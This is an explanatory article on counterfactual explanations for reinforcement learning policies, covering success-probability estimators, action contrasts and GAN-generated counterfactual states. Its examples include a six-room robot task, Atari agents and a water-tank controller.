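# Counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning policies, and why they fail when many action sequences reach the goal

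## Policies, action values and counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation of a reinforcement learning policy describes what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, or what would have had to be different for the agent to act differently. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The policy is the learned rule that assigns an action to each situation. Many policies are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's parameters why it produced a given action. A counterfactual explanation compares the actual decision with a nearby alternative, without examining the inside of the network.

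Researchers first developed counterfactual explanations for one-off automated decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. They applied them to reinforcement learning later, and adoption there has been slow. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and noted that counterfactual methods are still scarce. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, made a similar criticism and added that the existing methods had rarely been used outside grid worlds and Atari games. Their software library, EARL, applies four such methods to a simulated bike-sharing scheme, where the agent decides how many bikes to move between which stations.

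All of these methods need an alternative that differs from the actual decision in some way that matters, and sometimes there isn't one. If many action sequences reach the goal and the agent has little reason to prefer any of them, an explanation like "I went left because going right was worse" is either false or true by a negligible margin. The basic quantities of reinforcement learning make this problem precise.

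### A robot in six rooms

Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, trained a simulated humanoid robot on a small navigation task. The robot starts in room 0 of a six-room floor and has to reach a table in room 5. It can take two symmetric routes of three moves each, one through the left door into room 1 and the other through the right door into room 2. Each of the four rooms in between also has an exit that leaves the floor, and a robot that takes it cannot come back and fails the attempt.

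Suppose the left-hand route passes through rooms 1 and 3, the right-hand route passes through rooms 2 and 4, and the exits are on the outer side of the floor. In rooms 1 and 3, the left door is then the exit and the right door leads onward, and the reverse is true in rooms 2 and 4.

The *state* is the situation the agent is in, which for this robot is the room number. In every state, the robot's three *actions* are to take the left door, take the right door or stay put. The *reward* is a number that the environment returns after an action. It is +1 for reaching room 5, −1 for leaving the floor and 0 otherwise. The *discount factor*, written γ, makes later rewards count for less. Cruz and colleagues set it to 0.9, so each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth.

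The *action value* or *Q-value* combines these. It is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows a policy π. In the notation of Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, a system that uses language models to answer questions about trained controllers, and leaving out their further split of the reward into components, it reads

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_{t}\,\middle|\,s_0=s,\;a_0=a,\;\pi\right]$$

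where $r_t$ is the reward at step *t* and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything that chance might do. For a robot that always takes a shortest route to the table after its first action, the values are easy to compute:

| Robot in | Left door | Right door | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Room 1 | −1 (exit) | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Room 3 | −1 (exit) | 1 | 0.9 |

Rooms 2 and 4 have the same numbers with left and right swapped. From room 0, the robot gets the reward of 1 on its third move whichever door it picks, so both doors are worth 0.81 after two steps of discounting. The *action gap* is the difference in value between the chosen action and the alternative, which is zero in room 0. Room 0 is therefore a *tie*, a state where two or more actions have equal values or values too close for the difference to matter. Room 3 is far from a tie, because one door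 is worth 1 and the other −1.

A Q-value such as 0.81 means little to someone who doesn't know the reward scheme. Cruz and colleagues therefore prefer the *success probability*, the chance of reaching the goal after taking an action in a state, which they estimate in three ways. Actions with the same success probability can have different Q-values. For the same competent robot, staying in room 0 has a success probability of 100%, as does going through either door, because the robot will still get to the table. Staying has a lower Q-value only because the robot gets there a step later.

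Like the Q-value, the success probability depends on the policy that the agent follows afterwards. Suppose that after its first move the robot picks among its three actions at random. Staying only delays its departure, so it leaves each middle room through the onward door half the time and through the exit half the time. It therefore gets through two such rooms one time in four. The success probability of the left door drops from 100% to 25%, even though the building is the same.

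If the robot becomes competent in rooms 2 and 4 but still acts at random in rooms 1 and 3, its probability of success is 100% through the right door and 25% through the left. The robot can truthfully report an action gap of 75 percentage points between two mirror-image routes. The gap comes entirely from what this robot would do next, but a listener will probably take it as information about the rooms. One of the estimators that Cruz and colleagues use updates an action's success probability from the action the robot itself picks in the next state, so poor choices later on a route lower the estimate for the door that leads to it.

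### The smallest change that flips a decision

The standard definition of a counterfactual explanation comes from outside reinforcement learning. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted to give people useful information about automated decisions without exposing the inside of the model. In their example, an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 is refused a loan but would have got it with an income of £45,000. In general form, the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned another if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Many such statements may be true of a single case. The ideal one changes as little as possible, and so describes what philosophers call the closest possible world in which the decision is different.

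Finding it is an optimisation problem. Let *f* be the trained model, *x* the original input, *y′* the output that the user would like to see and *x′* a candidate input. Wachter and colleagues solve

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^{2}+d(x,x')$$

The first term shrinks to zero as the model's output for *x′* approaches the target. The second, *d*, is the distance between the candidate and the original. The weight λ sets their relative importance. In practice, one finds the best *x′* for some λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. The model's parameters stay fixed, and only *x′* changes.

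The counterfactual then depends on how "distance" is defined. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies across the data), then adding up the results. A given change therefore adds less distance when the feature varies a lot. Minimising a sum of absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the counterfactual easier to put into a sentence.

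They also show that with a poorly chosen distance, the nearest input can describe a student who couldn't exist. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race, then searched for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the search gave race, which the data records as 0 or 1, fractional and even negative values. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search produced a previous grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. Rescaling each feature by its spread brought the grade averages back into the normal range.

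Later work turned such troubles into a checklist. As Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, a counterfactual should have:

- *validity*: the model really does produce the other output;
- *proximity*: the changed case resembles the original;
- *sparsity*: only a few features change;
- *plausibility*: the changed case could actually occur (they call this closeness to the data manifold);
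- *actionability*: it doesn't tell people to alter their age or country of origin.

They add two more demanding requirements. The changes should respect cause and effect, so a counterfactual that gives someone a master's degree should also make them older. Ideally, the user also gets *recourse*, a list of steps that lead from the original case to the counterfactual. A counterfactual can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Proximity and sparsity conflict fairly often, since a squared distance favours small changes to every feature, while an absolute distance favours larger changes to a few.

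### Why a sequence of decisions is different

A policy also maps an input to an output, so one could apply that formula to it directly, with state features in place of income and an action in place of the loan decision. Gajcin and Dusparic observe that the first counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning did roughly this, and argue that it ignores most of what is particular to an agent acting over time.

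Loan applications are independent of one another, but an agent's current state depends on its earlier states and actions, and the reason for an action may lie several steps in the past or future. Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate this with a grid in which an agent must pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour, while some squares are ice and carry a small risk of a large penalty. If someone asks why the agent moved right, one good answer is that it picked up the blue key earlier, and another is that the blue lock is to the right. If the move crosses ice, the answer may be that the agent prioritises speed over safety. A list of changed features in the current state could miss all of these explanations.

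A counterfactual might vary the agent's goal, the weight it gives to competing objectives, outside events or social expectations, as well as the features of the state. In their taxi example, a passenger on an oddly long route would learn little from altered sensor readings, but a lot from hearing that the taxi is on its way to collect someone else. The outcome that changes may be a single action, a plan or the whole policy, and a passenger is more likely to ask about the route than about a small turn of the steering wheel.

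Methods that search for counterfactuals in one-step classification usually use the training data, both as a source of candidates and to judge which candidates are realistic. A reinforcement learning agent has no such data set. One can run the policy and record the states it visits, but these are only the states it reaches while pursuing its current goal, and they will probably not include a counterfactual about a different goal.

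Similarity between states can also be misleading. In an interview for AIhub's *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022), Gajcin pointed out that two states can have similar features even when one is hard to reach from the other. In one example, a standard algorithm had to find a chess position similar to the original in which a particular move would be best. The position it found looks very similar, but no sequence of legal moves leads to it from the original. Gajcin and Dusparic would therefore measure proximity partly by how many actions it takes to get from one state to the other, and how reliably those actions work. Reliability matters when actions have random outcomes, as in a second version of the six-room task, where Cruz and colleagues gave every move a one-in-ten chance of not reaching its intended destination.

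How much reachability matters depends on what the explanation is for. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change next time. An unreachable chess position is useless for learning what to change, but it may be fine for understanding a decision, since a player can learn something about a program's style from a position that could never arise in this game. Gajcin and Dusparic focus mostly on advice, where their case for reachability is strongest.

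### Three requests

People who ask an agent to account for itself may want quite different things, and the methods differ accordingly.

An *action contrast* answers the question "Why not that action?" by comparing the chosen action with the one the user has in mind. Kim and colleagues separate such requests from broader ones, such as how a more cautious controller would have behaved or what a simple on-off rule would have done. *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022) gives an action contrast for a robot one move from the table, in a version of the task with a fourth action, moving straight ahead. Asked why it did not go right, the robot answers that going right had a 0% probability of reaching the table and going straight had 100%. This is about as informative as an action contrast can be, but in room 0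 the same template gives 100% against 100%, or 0.81 against 0.81. Neither pair of numbers shows what made the robot choose the door it went through.

A *counterfactual state* is a state similar to the actual one, but in which the policy would choose a different action. The robot goes right in room 1 and left in room 2, the mirror image of room 1, so room 2 is a candidate counterfactual. The change is valid, affects only one feature and produces a real room. It also correctly shows the user that the robot's choice changes with the side the exit is on, but the robot cannot get from room 1 to room 2.

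Gajcin and colleagues handle this by splitting the request in two. One of their methods searches forward from the present state for a series of actions that leads to a different decision. Another goes back a few steps and changes the agent's past actions. From room 1, the forward search would find nothing, because the only other room ahead where the robot has a choice is room 3, and it takes the right door there too. Going back one step is enough, because if the robot had taken the right door out of room 0, it would now be in room 2 and about to go left.

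The same question has a stranger answer for room 0, if we suppose that the robot went left there. The nearest state in which it goes right is room 1, one move away. This answer meets every criterion on the list but doesn't explain the choice of route, because going right in room 1 just means continuing onward. It would be more helpful to say that the robot would have gone right if the left door had been blocked, but that answer is available only if the state includes a feature for blocked doors and the policy has learned to respond to it.

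**What sequence would have changed the outcome?** A *counterfactual sequence* answers this question for a whole run. It is a series of actions close to the actual one that ends differently. Some of the methods Saulières describes limit how many actions may change. Suppose the robot went left into room 1 and then left again, out through the exit. Changing only the second action would fix the run, since the right door leads to room 3, one move from the table. Changing only the first would also work, since going right and then left leads through room 2 to room 4, which is also one move from the table. Both repairs change one action, so we can't choose between them by counting changes, although most people would say the mistake was taking the exit, not the first move.

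When a run succeeds, the user may want to know whether the route mattered. The robot went left, right, right and reached the table. If it had taken the opposite action at every step, going right, left, left, it would have reached the same table in the same number of moves.

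## Explaining why another action was not chosen

An action contrast needs the action the agent took (A), the action the user asks about (B), a number for each, and a sentence template to put them in. The template is usually something like "I did not do B because it has a y% chance of success, while A has x%". Such a template is easy to write, so the quality of the explanation depends mostly on the numbers.

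Cruz (2023), in *Explainable Robotics Systems in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, gives two sets of numbers for a single decision. An agent in a small grid world has moved down, and someone asks why it didn't move left.

| | Down | Right | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | −0.181 | −0.411 | −0.998 | −0.998 |
| Success probability | 73.6% | 65.6% | 0% | 0% |

In terms of Q-values, the agent did not choose left because left has a value of −0.998 and down has −0.181. This is accurate but not much use to a lay person. Down is the best available action and leads to the goal about three times in four, but its negative value makes it sound like a bad move. The scale is also arbitrary, since multiplying every reward by ten would multiply every Q-value by ten and leave the ranking of the actions unchanged. *Analysis of Explainable Goal-Driven Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous Simulated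 Environment* (Portugal, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) gives a Q-value of 80 in a car-racing game as an example of an answer that would make no sense to a player.

Cruz and colleagues reused the grid in their questionnaire on robot explanations, where non-experts rated the probabilities as far more useful than the Q-values. The published question gives the chosen action's Q-value as 0.181, apparently missing a minus sign. Readers have no way to notice this error, whereas they would notice a success probability above 100%.

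Success probabilities can misstate the agent's reason, however, because the agent chooses by Q-value. Suppose a delivery robot prefers a fast route with a 95% chance of success to a slow one with 99%, because its reward includes a bonus for speed. The template would then produce "I did not take the slow route because it has a 99% chance of success, while the fast route has 95%", which is a reason to take the slow route. Before filling in the sentence, a system should check that Q-values and success probabilities rank the actions the same way. If they don't, it should mention the time or cost that made the difference.

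The explanation also has to give the probability of success for both actions. Portugal and colleagues imagine a player asking why the car turned left instead of right on the first curve. They suggest answering that turning left has a 75% probability of finishing the track. That doesn't answer the question, since turning right might have the same probability.

### Three ways to estimate the chance of success

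An agent doesn't normally learn success probabilities, so someone has to add them. Cruz and colleagues do this in three ways, all attached to the same training procedure, SARSA. After each move, SARSA adjusts the Q-value of the action just taken:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here *s′* and *a′* are the next state and action. The term in brackets is a newer estimate, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next action. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the newer one.

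The *memory-based* method counts. During each attempt at the task, the agent keeps a list of every state it visits and the action it takes there. A counter $T_t$ for each state-action pair goes up every time the agent uses that pair. If the attempt reaches the goal, a second counter $T_s$ goes up for everything on the list. The success probability is then

$$P_s=\frac{T_s}{T_t}$$

If the robot has left room 0 through the left door 40 times and reached the table in 30 of those attempts, the left door has a success probability of 75%. Saulières notes that the method can also record the number of moves to the goal, which makes it possible to estimate, for example, how likely the agent is to get there in eight steps. This restores some of the information about speed that the success probability leaves out.

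Cruz and colleagues put the memory cost at the number of states, times the number of actions, times the average length of an attempt, times the number of attempts, and conclude that the method is unsuitable for large or continuous problems. (Their pseudocode empties the list at the start of every attempt. Written that way, the method should need only the two sets of counters and one attempt's list, which is much less. But it would still need a separate counter for every state, which rules out camera images.)

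A more serious weakness for explanation is that the counts include every attempt since the start of training. A robot that fails its first 50 attempts and succeeds in the next 50 gets an estimated success rate of 50%, although it now succeeds every time. The memory-based estimate averages over all the policies the robot has had, but the user is asking about the current one.

The *learning-based* method keeps a second table beside the Q-values and updates it in nearly the same way:

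$$\mathbb{P}(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}(s,a)+\alpha\left[\varphi+\mathbb{P}(s',a')\right]$$

A success flag φ, which is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, replaces the reward. Cruz and colleagues set the discount factor to 1, so it drops out of the formula and a success three moves away counts as much as an immediate one. The second table does not affect behaviour, so designers can shape the reward however they like to speed up learning without distorting the explanation.

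Estimates of success spread backwards through this table slowly. Suppose every estimate starts at zero, the learning rate is 0.3, and the robot walks through rooms 0, 1 and 3 to the goal three times in a row. The estimate for the last door rises from 0 to 0.3, then 0.51, then 0.657. The estimate for the door out of room 1 is updated only from the estimate for room 3, so it stays at 0 after the first walk, then rises to 0.09 and 0.216. The first door ends at 0.027, a 2.7% chance of success, although the robot has succeeded in every attempt and the memory-based method would give 100%.

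The method stores one extra number for each state-action pair, which doubles the memory needed for the Q-values alone. When there are too many states for a table, a second neural network can estimate these numbers instead. Portugal and colleagues built one for the racing game, with a function that restricts its output to between 0 and 1. In their printed algorithm, however, the network learns from discounted rewards, like the Q-network, and not from a success flag. Its output therefore looks more like a compressed Q-value than a probability, despite being between 0 and 1.

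The *introspection-based* method stores nothing extra and converts the Q-value directly. Suppose the only reward is *R*, which the agent receives on reaching the goal. If the discount applies *n* times on the way, then $Q(s,a)\approx R\gamma^{n}$, and solving for *n* gives the estimated distance to the reward:

$$n\approx\log_{\gamma}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R}$$

Cruz and colleagues then turn the distance into a probability:

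$$\hat{P}_s\approx\left[(1-\sigma)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R}+1\right)\right]_{0}^{1}$$

Here σ is the chance that a move doesn't have its intended result, and the outer brackets mean that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1. The method works for any agent with Q-values, including one whose only input is images.

The distance estimate follows from the definition of a Q-value, but the conversion to a probability doesn't. Cruz and colleagues chose the logarithm, the ½ and the 1 to make the curve resemble those of the other two methods and stay in a plausible range. With γ = 0.9 and no randomness, the formula subtracts about 2.3 percentage points for every further move between the agent and the goal. An agent 44 moves away gets a success probability of zero, even if it is certain to arrive. The formula therefore treats delay as risk, which a success probability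 was supposed to avoid. It also applies the factor 1 − σ only once, whether the agent has two uncertain moves left or twenty.

The formula also fails for negative Q-values, because they have no logarithm. It can't be used in the grid world at the start of this section, where even the best action has a Q-value of −0.181. Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022) avoid this in *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios* by rescaling the Q-values first, but rescaling causes other problems.

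Some tasks also have no final reward to use as *R*. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task* (Ayala, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) instead used the largest reward available in a single step and tested the formula on the arcade game Space Invaders. The formula converted Q-values of around 7 into success probabilities of about 68%. That result is consistent with an *R* of 30, the reward for shooting a ship in the top row. But an occasional bonus ship is worth 200, and with *R* = 200 the same Q-value gives 27%. All nine trained agents could destroy the alien swarm, so neither percentage is an obvious measure of success.

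### How closely the estimates agree

Cruz and colleagues compared the three methods on the six-room task. They trained 20 robots for 300 attempts each, with a learning rate of 0.3, and averaged the results. The robots picked actions by a softmax rule, which makes actions with higher Q-values more likely but gives every action some chance. Cruz and colleagues used the memory-based estimate as the benchmark because it comes directly from the robots' experience. As a control, they also made a copy of the memory-based estimates with 20% random noise.

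The table shows the mean squared error against the benchmark for the three actions in room 0.

| | Learning-based | Introspection-based | Noisy copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No random moves** | | | |
| Left | 0.0117 | 0.0095 | 0.0187 |
| Right | 0.0110 | 0.0065 | 0.0245 |
| Stay | 0.0178 | 0.0083 | 0.0226 |
| **10% random moves** | | | |
| Left | 0.0153 | 0.0058 | 0.0271 |
| Right | 0.0171 | 0.0068 | 0.0166 |
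| Stay | 0.0161 | 0.0045 | 0.0218 |

These errors are squares of numbers below 1, which makes them look small. Their square roots run from about 0.07 to 0.13 for the two methods under test, so an estimate is typically 7 to 13 percentage points away from the benchmark. That is accurate enough to tell a safe door from an exit, but not to support an explanation like "I went left because it has 91% and right has 88%". In one case, the right door with random moves, the learning-based method had a slightly larger error than the noisy copy (0.0171 against 0.0166).

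Cruz and colleagues also report high correlations between the methods, but these are weak evidence, because every curve starts low and climbs as the robots learn, and any two such curves will correlate. The benchmark has the lag described above, so a method can agree with it and still be wrong. The comparison covers only room 0, where the three actions end up with nearly equal estimates, so it hardly tests whether a method can tell a good action from a bad one.

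### A contrast that works

Room 1 is a better test, because its left door is an exit. Cruz and colleagues report the following success probabilities there after 300 attempts, with 10% random moves:

| Method | Right door | Left door (exit) | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-based | 86.91% | 4.76% | 82 points |
| Learning-based | 93.75% | 14.60% | 79 points |
| Introspection-based | 85.93% | 22.67% | 63 points |

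The exit has some chance of success because a robot that tries to leave occasionally ends up somewhere else. All three methods give the right-hand door a much higher chance, and from an explanation such as "I did not go left because that has a 5% chance of reaching the table, while going right has 87%", the user learns something true and important about the building.

The task is small enough to work out what the numbers should be. Assume that the robot always tries the onward door after its first move, and that the 10% of stray moves divide equally between the two unintended results. From room 3, the robot then reaches the table with probability 0.9, leaves the floor with probability 0.05, and stays where it is and tries again with probability 0.05. Writing $V_3$ and $V_1$ for the chances of success from rooms 3 and 1,

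$$V_3=0.9+0.05\,V_3\approx0.947,\qquad V_1=0.9\,V_3+0.05\,V_1\approx0.897$$

The right door in room 1 therefore has a success probability of about 90%. The left door succeeds only if the robot strays into room 3 or stays in room 1, so its success probability is 0.05 × 0.947 + 0.05 × 0.897, or about 9%. The memory-based estimates are a few percentage points too low for both doors, as expected from an average that includes the robots' early mistakes. The learning-based estimates are 4 or 5 points too high. The introspection-based estimate is close for the right door and about 13 points too high for the exit.

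The introspection-based figure for the exit has a further problem. Cruz and colleagues give Q-values of 0.8166 for the right door and 0.1202 for the left. With σ = 0.1 and *R* = 1, the formula gives

$$0.9\left(\tfrac12\log_{10}0.8166+1\right)\approx0.860,\qquad 0.9\left(\tfrac12\log_{10}0.1202+1\right)\approx0.486$$

The first result matches the published 85.93%. The second is 49%, more than twice the published 22.67%.

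Averaging may explain the difference, although this is an inference. The published figures are averages over 20 robots, and converting each robot's Q-value to a probability before averaging gives a different result from converting the average Q-value. Suppose a third of the robots had a Q-value of 0.36 for the exit and the rest had 0, which the clipping turns into a probability of 0. The average Q-value would be 0.12 and the average probability 23%, close to both published numbers. For the right door, the order would hardly matter as long as the robots had similar Q-values.

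It is also odd that the left door's Q-value is positive. The robot loses a point for leaving the floor, and the left door takes it off the floor nine times out of ten, so under the assumptions above that door's Q-value should be around −0.83. Without that penalty, the two doors would have Q-values of about 0.80 and 0.08, which are much closer to the published pair. Perhaps the penalty didn't apply in this run, or negative values were cut off before the averaging.

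Someone building an explanation can avoid part of this problem by using the Q-values of the one robot the user is looking at, instead of an average over separately trained robots. The size of the error matters too. Even at 49%, the exit would be 37 points below the right door and the robot's choice would still look sensible, but the user would believe that a door leading off the floor has about an even chance of success.

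### The sorting arm

Cruz and colleagues also tried the introspection-based method on a simulated robot arm that sorts six objects from a central table onto two side tables. The arm receives a 64-by-64-pixel camera image and can grab, drop, move left or move right. It earns 0.4 for each of the first five objects it sorts correctly and 1 for the last, for a total of 3. It loses a point for sorting an object wrongly, which also ends the attempt, and receives a small penalty for taking more than 18 steps. Because the states are images, the memory-based method is infeasible, and the learning-based method would need a second network.

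After 300 attempts, the average success probability across ten trained arms was 59% for grabbing an object first and 38% for moving left first. The suggested answer to "why didn't you move left?" puts these two numbers into the template. The answer is easy to follow, and the preference for grabbing makes sense because the arm must hold an object before it can deliver one to the side table.

The percentages are harder to defend because the formula assumes a single reward at the end, while the arm collects rewards along the way. If an arm that never fails sorted one object every three steps, its first action would have a discounted value of about 1.12, which the formula with *R* = 3 would convert to only a 79% chance of success. There is no memory-based benchmark here to show how far 59% is from the share of attempts in which the arms sorted everything.

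For their questionnaire, Cruz and colleagues used Q-values and probabilities from the same task, which makes another check possible:

| First action | Q-value | Published probability | Formula with *R* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grab | 0.465 | 60.8% | 59.5% |
| Move right | 0.237 | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Move left | 0.161 | 38.4% | 36.5% |

Two of the three roughly agree, and moving right is off by ten points. The 17-point gap between right and left is also suspicious, because neither side should be much better for an empty arm above the central table, and a competent arm that moved the wrong way could move back and lose only a step or two. The gap probably comes from what these particular arms had learned to do next. The same may be true of much of the 21-point gap between grabbing and moving left, so these numbers aren't enough to conclude that "moving left would probably have failed."

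### Contrasts that describe consequences

A single percentage for each action doesn't show the user what would go wrong. A system can instead split the reward into named parts and learn a separate Q-value for each. Saulières describes how this *reward decomposition* lets a system compare two actions part by part, for instance to show that a faster robot movement gains one kind of reward and loses another. The delivery robot with the fast and slow routes could then report the real reason for its choice, that it gave up a little safety for speed. The numbers are still in units of reward, but the user at least knows which part of the reward each one measures.

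Another remedy is to simulate both options and describe how their consequences differ. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) use a grid world with traps, a forest and a monster. A user might ask why the agent goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The method builds a policy that follows the user's suggestion, then simulates both that policy and the agent's in a model of the environment. Trained classifiers translate the simulated states and outcomes into descriptions such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster". The explanation then lists either the consequences that occur only under the agent's policy or all the consequences that the two policies don't share.

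The template for such an answer has slots for situations, good outcomes and bad outcomes instead of the numbers in the earlier templates. The user can learn that the suggested route leads past the monster, which is more useful than learning that it has a 40% chance of success. When the environment is random, van der Waa and colleagues suggest following the most probable transition at each step to get a single path. A route with a 5% chance of a fatal trap would then look safe, because the trap is not on the most probable path. As an alternative, they mention a Markov chain, which keeps the probabilities of the different transitions.

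Language models have made the fixed template less necessary. In TalkToAgent, by Kim and colleagues, one language model identifies the type of question and another writes the answer. The test case is a set of four connected water tanks with two pumps. When a user asks what would happen with pump 1 at 2.5 volts, the system holds that voltage for 200 seconds of simulated time, or ten control steps, and then returns control to the trained policy. It plots the water levels and rewards with and without this change, and the second language model explains the plots in terms of how the tanks affect each other.

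Holding the alternative action for several steps matters in a task like this because changing one 20-second step might barely alter a water level. The approach needs a simulator but no definition of success, so it suits a controller that runs indefinitely and only has to stay near a target. With a few worked examples in its instructions, GPT-4.1 picked the right kind of explanation for 97.5% of 90 test questions. Kim and colleagues assessed the written explanations only qualitatively, so they give no figure for how often the text matched the simulation.

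## Finding a changed state in which the policy acts differently

An action contrast keeps the situation fixed and varies the action. One can also keep the policy fixed and vary the situation until the policy picks the action the user had in mind. If the agent chose *a* in state *s* and the user expected *a′*, the task is to find

$$s'=\arg\min_{x\in X}\,d(s,x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\pi(x)=a'$$

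where *X* is the set of states that the search may consider and *d* measures how far each one is from the original. This is the loan problem again, with an action in place of the lender's decision.

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Pac-Man. The agent doesn't take the shortest path to a pill, and an observer can't tell whether it is avoiding a ghost or has failed to recognise the path. In the counterfactual state the ghost is gone and the agent takes the shortest path, which suggests that the ghost was the reason. An action contrast could show that the short path had a lower value, but not that the ghost was responsible.

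The answer depends heavily on *X* and *d*. If *X* contains every possible image, the nearest one that flips the decision may look identical to the original, because tiny changes to pixel values can alter a neural network's output. When two actions are nearly tied, almost any change is enough to flip the choice. A useful method must therefore restrict the search to states that mean something to a person. Saulières found only five methods that produce counterfactual states. Three of them use generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

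### Searching the agent's own representation

Olson, Khanna and colleagues developed the earliest of these methods, for agents that play Atari games, in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021). They split the agent's network into two parts. The larger part, *A*, turns the game image *s* into a list of 256 numbers, *z* = *A*(*s*). This list is a *latent representation*, a compressed summary of what the agent uses to choose an action. The last layer, π, turns *z* into a probability for each action.

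To draw new images, Olson and colleagues train an encoder *E*, which compresses an image *s* into 16 numbers, *E*(*s*), and a generator *G*, which redraws the image from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities. If they trained only for accurate redrawing, *G* could ignore the action probabilities, because *E*(*s*) would already contain everything it needed. They therefore add a discriminator that predicts the action probabilities from *E*(*s*), and train the encoder to make that prediction as uncertain as possible. This removes information relevant to the choice of action from *E*(*s*), so *G* has to get it from the probabilities. Changing the probabilities should then change the relevant parts of the image and leave the rest alone.

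Simply setting the probability of *a′* to 100% tends to produce unrealistic images. To find more typical probabilities, Olson and colleagues use another network, a Wasserstein autoencoder, with an encoder $E_w$ and a decoder $D_w$. It compresses *z* into a space of 128 numbers that has fewer "holes", meaning points that decode into nonsense. The method then takes four steps:

1. Encode the original state as $E_w(A(s))$.
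2. Starting from there, use gradient descent to find the point

$$z_w^*=\arg\min_{z_w}\;\lVert z_w-E_w(A(s))\rVert_2^2+\log\bigl(1-\pi(D_w(z_w),a')\bigr)$$

3. Decode that point to get new action probabilities.
4. Give these to *G* together with *E*(*s*), and *G* draws the counterfactual state.

The squared distance keeps the new point close to the original, and the logarithm falls as *a′* becomes more likely. The formula doesn't always pick the smallest change that flips the decision, because a distant state where the agent is almost certain to take *a′* can score better than a nearby one where it only just prefers *a′*. The encoded points all have length 1, so the squared distance between any two is at most 4, while raising the probability of *a′* from 50% to 99% lowers the logarithm by 3.9.

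Some of the results are easy to interpret. In Space Invaders, removing one enemy changes the agent's action from "move left and shoot" to "move right". In Q\*bert, where the player hops between cubes to change their colour, the agent would have hopped up and left if it had already visited the cube up and to the right. Other results show impossible states. One image from the submarine game Seaquest has two submarines, which never happened in the training data. Small objects such as bullets also sometimes disappear. Olson and colleagues reduce this problem by ignoring very small pixel errors in training, since the many easy background pixels would otherwise outweigh the few that make up a bullet.

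A set of counterfactual states can reveal more about an agent than any single state. Olson and colleagues trained a Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own ship, and the ship didn't move in any of the counterfactual states they generated for the agent.

They also tried searching 25 million recorded frames for those where the agent took a different action, then picking the one whose *z* was closest to the original's. These images are always real, but some show a game that has just restarted or has many more or fewer enemies.

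A more basic weakness is that nothing checks whether the agent would choose *a′* if it saw the generated image. The search checks only that a point in the latent space leads to *a′*.

### Translating from one action to another

Huber and colleagues use the requested action more directly. They sort states into domains according to what the agent does in them, so that domain $A_i=\{s:\pi(s)=a_i\}$ contains every state in which it takes action $a_i$. Making a counterfactual is then like translating a picture of a horse into one of a zebra while keeping the background the same. They adapt StarGAN, an existing network for translating images between several domains. Its generator takes an image and the requested action, and its training minimises

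$$L_G=L_{adv}+\lambda_{cls}\,L_{cls}+\lambda_{rec}\,L_{rec}$$

The adversarial loss $L_{adv}$ is low when the discriminator rates the generated images as realistic. The classification loss is $-\log D_{cls}(a'\mid G(s,a'))$, where $D_{cls}$ is a part of the discriminator trained to predict the agent's action from an image. The reconstruction loss, $\lVert s-G(G(s,a'),a)\rVert_1$, measures how much the image differs from the original after being translated to the new action and back. It discourages changes unrelated to the action.

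The method needs only recorded images and the agent's action for each, so it works for any kind of agent. Huber and colleagues make the agent move at random 20% of the time while recording to get more varied states. They then discard the frames with random actions, remove duplicates and even out the number of frames per action. Without this preparation, the share of valid counterfactuals for one Pac-Man agent fell from 59% to 45%.

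They compared the two methods on three Pac-Man agents with different rewards and on Olson and colleagues' two Space Invaders agents. They counted a generated image as "valid" if the agent took the requested action when given that image.

| Agent | Valid, GANterfactual-RL | Valid, Olson and colleagues | Unchanged pixel values, GANterfactual-RL | Unchanged pixel values, Olson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
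| Pac-Man, standard reward | 59% | 28% | 73% | 33% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 49% | 20% | 70% | 32% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for surviving | 46% | 20% | 45% | 32% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% | 97% | 89% |
| Space Invaders, can't see its ship | 53% | 17% | 96% | 94% |

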